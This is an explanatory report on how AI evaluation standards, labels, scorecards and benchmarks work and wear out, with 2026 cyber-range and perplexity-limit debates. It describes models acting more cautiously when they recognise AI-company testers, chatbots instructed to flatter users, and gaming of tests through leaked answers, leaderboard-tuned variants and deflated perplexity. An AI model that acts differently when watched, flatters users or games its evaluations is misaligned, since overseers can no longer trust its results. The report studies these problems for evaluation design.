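Researchers have mostly tested AI labels by asking people to imagine using a system. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) asked Swiss adults how much they would trust an AI in two situations, such as diagnosing an illness and planning a route. They rated the AI again after learning that it had earned the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss certificate. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked people in Germany to imagine investing an inheritance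 of €100,000 through an automated adviser. Some read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified the adviser, and others read that it had been verified by mathematical proof.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning in conditions closer to real use. Participants discussed an actual conflict in their lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

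| Experiment | People | Effect on trust | Effect on choices or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Up from 49 to 58 out of 100 for high-stakes uses, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes uses | Stated willingness to use the AI also rose |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520, including a group with a human adviser | No significant change | No significant change in the amount invested |
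| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 | Slightly lower with the warning | No reliable change in whether people thought they were right or wanted to repair the relationship |

The positive result comes from the Swiss survey, which had the weakest design of the three. Everyone in it rated the same AI with and without the label, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The other two experiments randomly assigned people to different labels. In Germany, people invested an average of about €51,700 with no assurance, €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but chance could easily explain differences of that size.

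Wording may also have mattered. The German participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. The Swiss label carried broader promises about security, data protection, reliability and fairness. Stating what a certificate does not cover might remove most of its effect on trust, which would be good if the trust was unjustified.

None of these experiments put the same label on good and bad systems to see whether people could still tell them apart, so they can't measure undeserved trust directly. There are still reasons to worry about it. The Digital Trust Label raised trust in AI for uses such as medical diagnosis, even though it doesn't certify how often an AI gives the right answer. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust", and only two understood the label's term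 "fair user interaction" as intended.

People also treat a grade as evidence of things it doesn't measure. Kang's *Effect of Information on Consumer Perception* found that New York restaurants with an A for hygiene tended to get higher ratings for food, decor and service. Cleaner restaurants may be better in other ways too, but the letter had a larger association with these ratings than the inspection score did. Tausch and colleagues cite an older study in which customers took a web seal certifying a shop's business practices as a sign of good products. In their own experiment, people who read about the mathematical proof felt they understood the adviser better, although the researchers didn't test whether they did.

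In the chatbot experiment, the warning made people a little more sceptical of the chatbot but didn't protect them from its flattery. This suggests that anyone testing an AI label needs to measure what people do as well as how much they say they trust the system.

Who awards the label also matters. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central body, and some worried that technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

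### Why a frontier model is harder to grade

Diners all want to avoid food poisoning, but people want different things from a frontier model. If one model scores 90 for programming and 60 for medical advice, and another scores the reverse, a grade that weights both equally gives both models 75, so neither a programmer nor a patient can use it to choose between them. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie raised a similar problem with grading American health plans, because some customers want the lowest price and others want the best care. He also warned that plans might try to improve their grades even where the criteria didn't suit them.

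A model's grade, like a certificate, can also be out of date within weeks. The label would have to show the version and the date, but many users don't know which version they are using.

The hardest problem is that a model's worst risks may fall on people who never use it. Avoiding a restaurant graded C protects the diner, but choosing a model that refuses to help with weapons mostly protects strangers, and the customer may find the refusals annoying. Customers may even prefer a faulty product. Ibrahim and colleagues note that users tend to prefer flattering AI to systems that push back.

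Carmakers had a similar problem with pedestrians, who don't choose the car that hits them. In Euro NCAP's early tests, no car scored more than two points for pedestrian protection. Since 2009, Euro NCAP has included it in a car's overall star rating, so a carmaker can't earn top marks by protecting only its customers. An AI grading scheme could likewise cap the overall grade of a model that endangers people who don't use it, though someone would have to decide how much danger justified the cap.

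Relying on consumers to compare evaluation results therefore suits narrow products, such as an AI tutor or a tool that writes up doctors' notes. For the largest risks from frontier models, published results will probably have more effect through journalists and campaigners.

### Scorecards for AI companies

Two public scorecards already grade AI companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades. Researchers at Stanford lead the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models.

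| Company | Safety Index, December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| Meta | F | D | D |

In the December 2025 edition, no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. Newspapers can easily print a letter grade, which helps the indirect route. But the panel depends heavily on what companies publish or tell it, and readers have to decide how far to trust a grade from an organisation with strong views on the subject. The rising grades don't prove that the index changed anything, because companies had other reasons to act and the criteria changed between editions.

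There is better evidence that developers responded to the transparency index. Their average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. During the second assessment, each developer released new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. The researchers had asked developers for reports and shown them where they fell short, so this disclosure was at least partly a response to the index.

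By December 2025 the average score had fallen back to about 40. Part of the fall came from tougher questions and a different group of companies, but Meta's score also dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The companies at the bottom were evidently willing to tolerate the embarrassment. Because the index measures openness, a company could score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

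Crash-test programmes buy the product and test it, but neither scorecard does this. Outsiders can test any released model by opening an ordinary account or downloading the weights, and could publish comparable results whether or not the developer cooperated. They still could not test internal models or, usually, what a closed model can do without its safeguards.

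## How can a standard keep up with the models without losing its adopters?

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index used tougher questions, so nobody can say exactly how much of the fall in scores came from companies becoming less open. Keeping the old questions would have made the scores easier to compare, but less useful as a guide to what companies should disclose now. Anyone who maintains an evaluation standard faces the same choice. A test can go out of date within months, but adopters want stable rules because they build software and contracts around them and want to compare this year's model with last year's.

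Frequent revision can drive adopters away. In the waiting game, each firm pays 6 to adopt and gains 9 a year once all ten have joined. If firms had to pay the full 6 again every six months, each would gain only 4.5 between payments and would do better to stop. Each version would have to last eight months for them to break even. But if a revision replaced only the tests and cost 1, each firm would still have a net gain of 3.5 every six months.

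### Hacking tests that lasted months

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI warned then that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the best models.

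The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the next model to complete AISI's 32-step test. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and also passed an industrial network test that every earlier model had failed.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

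The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also points out that the results don't reflect what the public versions would do, since AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Even so, if two models always beat a range, their success rates on it can't show which is the better hacker.

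Testers can still compare models on a test that has become too easy by recording how long each successful run takes and how much it costs. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A standard can also include tasks that no current model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of hacking challenges in four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones, which leaves room to measure improvement in later models. The difficulty labels are only rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on the Hard challenges (17%) than on the Easy ones (14%).

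Formal standards bodies can't keep pace with this. AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models soon exceeded that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. An ISO standard takes about three years to write. In that time, tasks would become about 23 times as long at the slower rate and about 200 times as long at the faster one. Neither extrapolation is very reliable, but a committee that chose its hacking tasks in the first year would probably publish an easy test.

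### How a fixed test wears out

Once a test becomes too easy, it no longer distinguishes between models. AI companies once advertised their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, more often than any others. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

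Test answers also leak into training data, because people post test questions online and developers collect web pages to train their models. If a model can solve 60% of a test's questions and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of all the questions, it will score 68%. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI tested for this by writing more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems to match a popular benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, but many of the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

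Even if no answers leak, developers can train a model for the test, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the crash test hit. In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranked second, but the version that Meta had released to the public later ranked 32nd.

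New questions won't help if models can recognise the tester. In August 2026 Transluce reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

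Fixed legal thresholds can go out of date too. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less than that. The law also counts later rounds of training toward the threshold, so it may still cover some of these models.

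### Replacing tests without starting again

The most direct way to prevent leaks is to keep the questions secret. NIST does this in its AI Technology Evaluation, which uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But outsiders then can't look for faulty questions like those in MMLU. Secrecy also weakens with use, because many models run only on their developers' servers, and a tester has to send the questions there. The tester could reduce this risk by getting the developer to agree not to keep the questions. It could also publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders could at least check past results.

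Regular retesting, which AIUC-1 requires every quarter, keeps results current as the model changes. It reduces openness very little, because the tester can publish every result. But developers can prepare for a fixed timetable, so the tester may need to keep some dates or tasks secret. Reusing questions also makes them more likely to leak.

When a test changes, its maintainers can number or date each version so that readers know not to mix figures from different versions. For example, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* specifies that it uses version 1.1 of METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete.

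Besides numbering each version of a test, testers need an overlap period in which they run some of the same models on both the old and new versions, so that scores can be compared. If a model scores 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, its odds of answering correctly are 9 to 1 on the old test and 3 to 7 on the new one, so the new test is 21 times as hard, measured by odds. A later model that scores 60% on the new test has odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 21 gives 31.5 to 1, or an expected score of about 97% on the old test. An adopter who saw only the published scores of 90% and then 60% might think that models were getting worse.

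The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a fuller version of this method, called item response theory, to combine many benchmarks. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a model doesn't have to take every test to get a score, so maintainers can drop old benchmarks and add new ones. This works only if the tests measure roughly the same ability. The combined score is harder for outsiders to interpret, since a hospital can't tell from a score of 149 how often a model will misread a prescription. An overlap also requires access to old models, which developers often retire. A standard's maintainers could ask developers to keep each model available to testers for a year after its replacement.

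The easiest approach for adopters is to keep the reporting rules stable and put the tests in an annex that a small group can revise. A company would report the harness, budget, number of attempts and model version the same way for years, even as the hacking test changed. Of the four remedies, this one reduces openness the least, and it lowers the risk of locking in a poor test. But developers would have a reason to lobby for easy replacements. A rule set in advance for when to retire a test would make that harder. For example, the rule could require the group to replace a test once models from two developers had passed 90% of it.

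### An attempt to agree on one measure

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). This measure might not need replacing so often. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and actions, comes later.

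Consider a passage of four words. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The words that actually appear had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying these gives 0.01, the probability of the whole passage, and the perplexity is

(1 ÷ 0.01)^(1/4) = 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.16.

On average, the model's uncertainty was about that of a choice among three equally likely words. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the natural logarithm of 3.16, which is about 1.15. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

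OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible.

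Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new and transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.69 would take more than eight years at the old pace but about 14 months at the new one.

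On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his own company's figures, from Claude 1 to unreleased models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, summarises Kaplan's comparison, which uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

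| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. It would also have given developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

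Comparing companies is also difficult, but this problem is easier to solve. Models process text in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If the passage above had eight tokens instead of four, a model that gave it the same overall probability of 0.01 would have a perplexity of 100^(1/8), or about 1.78. Davidmanheim points out that comparing raw perplexities would therefore put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token, and giving every company the same text, would fix this. OpenAI and Anthropic currently each use their own text, so readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

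A limit also reverses the usual incentive to cheat, because developers would want a model to look worse at prediction than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any text containing one, so its perplexity would be infinite. Subtler tricks could work too. In the four-word passage, cutting the probability of the last word from 0.1 to 0.0001 would raise the perplexity from about 3 to about 18. Larsen and colleagues think outside auditors could catch the obvious tricks by inspecting the training methods and data, but that it may sometimes be unclear what counts as cheating. They still support the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party oversees it.

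Kaplan would prefer to combine three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures. This would catch models like o3. However, capability scores depend on benchmarks that become less useful over time, whereas OpenAI could measure perplexity on the same text for every model since GPT-3.5. Perplexity may eventually become less useful too, because some text is impossible to predict and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

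The two measures would work better together. A third party could hold a secret text and report every developer's loss per character on it, which would give a long and comparable record. Any limit on development could also take account of the finished model. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures that companies usually keep secret, within two weeks of each other. But they haven't agreed on a text, a limit or anyone to enforce it, so there is no standard yet for others to adopt.

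### How would anyone know that a standard works?

A standards body can't tell whether it has changed anything by counting the documents it has published or the companies that have signed. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), which NIST commissioned from an emerita professor at New York University, recommends writing down in advance how a standard is supposed to work. Experts' time and earlier research go into drafting and consultation, which produce a published standard. Publication leads to adoption, which should in turn lead to goals such as more trustworthy AI. An evaluator collects data at each step to find where the process failed if the goals aren't met. A standard that nobody uses may need better publicity or simpler rules, but one that everybody follows without benefit probably has the wrong tests.

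The evaluator also has to estimate what would have happened without the standard. Say that adopters' reports disclose 45% of the required details before a standard appears and 75% two years later. It is tempting to credit the standard with all 30 points. But if reports from companies that didn't adopt it rose from 40% to 60% over the same period, about 20 of those points would probably have come anyway. The estimated effect is then

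(75 − 45) − (60 − 40) = 10 points.

This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. Lane warns that firms that help develop a voluntary standard may differ systematically from the rest. If they were already improving faster, the estimate would be too high. If the other companies copied parts of the standard without adopting it, the estimate would be too low. An evaluator can check several years of earlier reports for the first problem. Sometimes the best comparison is with companies that use another standard, since a new standard may replace an older one.

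Frontier AI has very few companies to compare. Six signed the September accord, so one unusual company can easily change the average. Lane accepts that a full evaluation may be impossible when there are too few cases. A smaller experiment may still be possible. If evaluators submitted 100 test reports to a common register, the people running it could choose half at random for an outside check before publication, much as *BMJ Open* did with trial reports. This would show whether checking improves reports, but not whether the whole standard makes AI safer.

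Results could also take a long time to appear. Lane cites agricultural research, where investments most often took 11 to 20 years to pay off. Evaluators of an AI standard will need earlier signs of progress. Lane suggests counting downloads and citations, surveying likely adopters, and checking whether published material follows the standard. Only the last comes close to measuring substantive adoption. Several other indicators would be harder to meet just by signing on to the standard.

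| Indicator | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Releases reported in full | Share of all new models whose reports contain every required detail | A company may call a new model an update |
| Speed of reporting | Days from a model's release to its report | A quick report may be a poor one |
| Results that outsiders reproduce | Share of randomly chosen results that a rerun confirms within a stated margin | Outsiders may be unable to rerun tests of internal models |
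| Releases changed because of a finding | Number of models delayed, restricted or repaired, with the finding that led to it | A low number could mean safe models or weak tests |
| Access refused | Share of evaluators' requests that the company turned down | Evaluators may ask only for what they expect to get |
| Purchases affected | Share of tenders in which test evidence changed the winner | Buyers may be unable to judge the evidence |

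The number of changed releases is the most persuasive of these, because delaying a model costs a company money. But companies also change releases for reasons unrelated to a standard. OpenAI halted a rollout in September 2026 because of its own safety concerns, so an evaluator should count only changes that followed from a test the standard required. A company could also stage an easy repair to improve its record, but this is less likely if it has to publish the finding and let an outsider confirm it.

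All these comparisons need figures from before the standard took effect. Reed and colleagues' grades provide them for STREAM, but only for three developers. The September accord's signatories have until the end of January 2027 to adopt their minimum standards, so researchers still have a few weeks to grade the companies' latest reports. They could also grade reports from Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers, and repeat the grading a year later.
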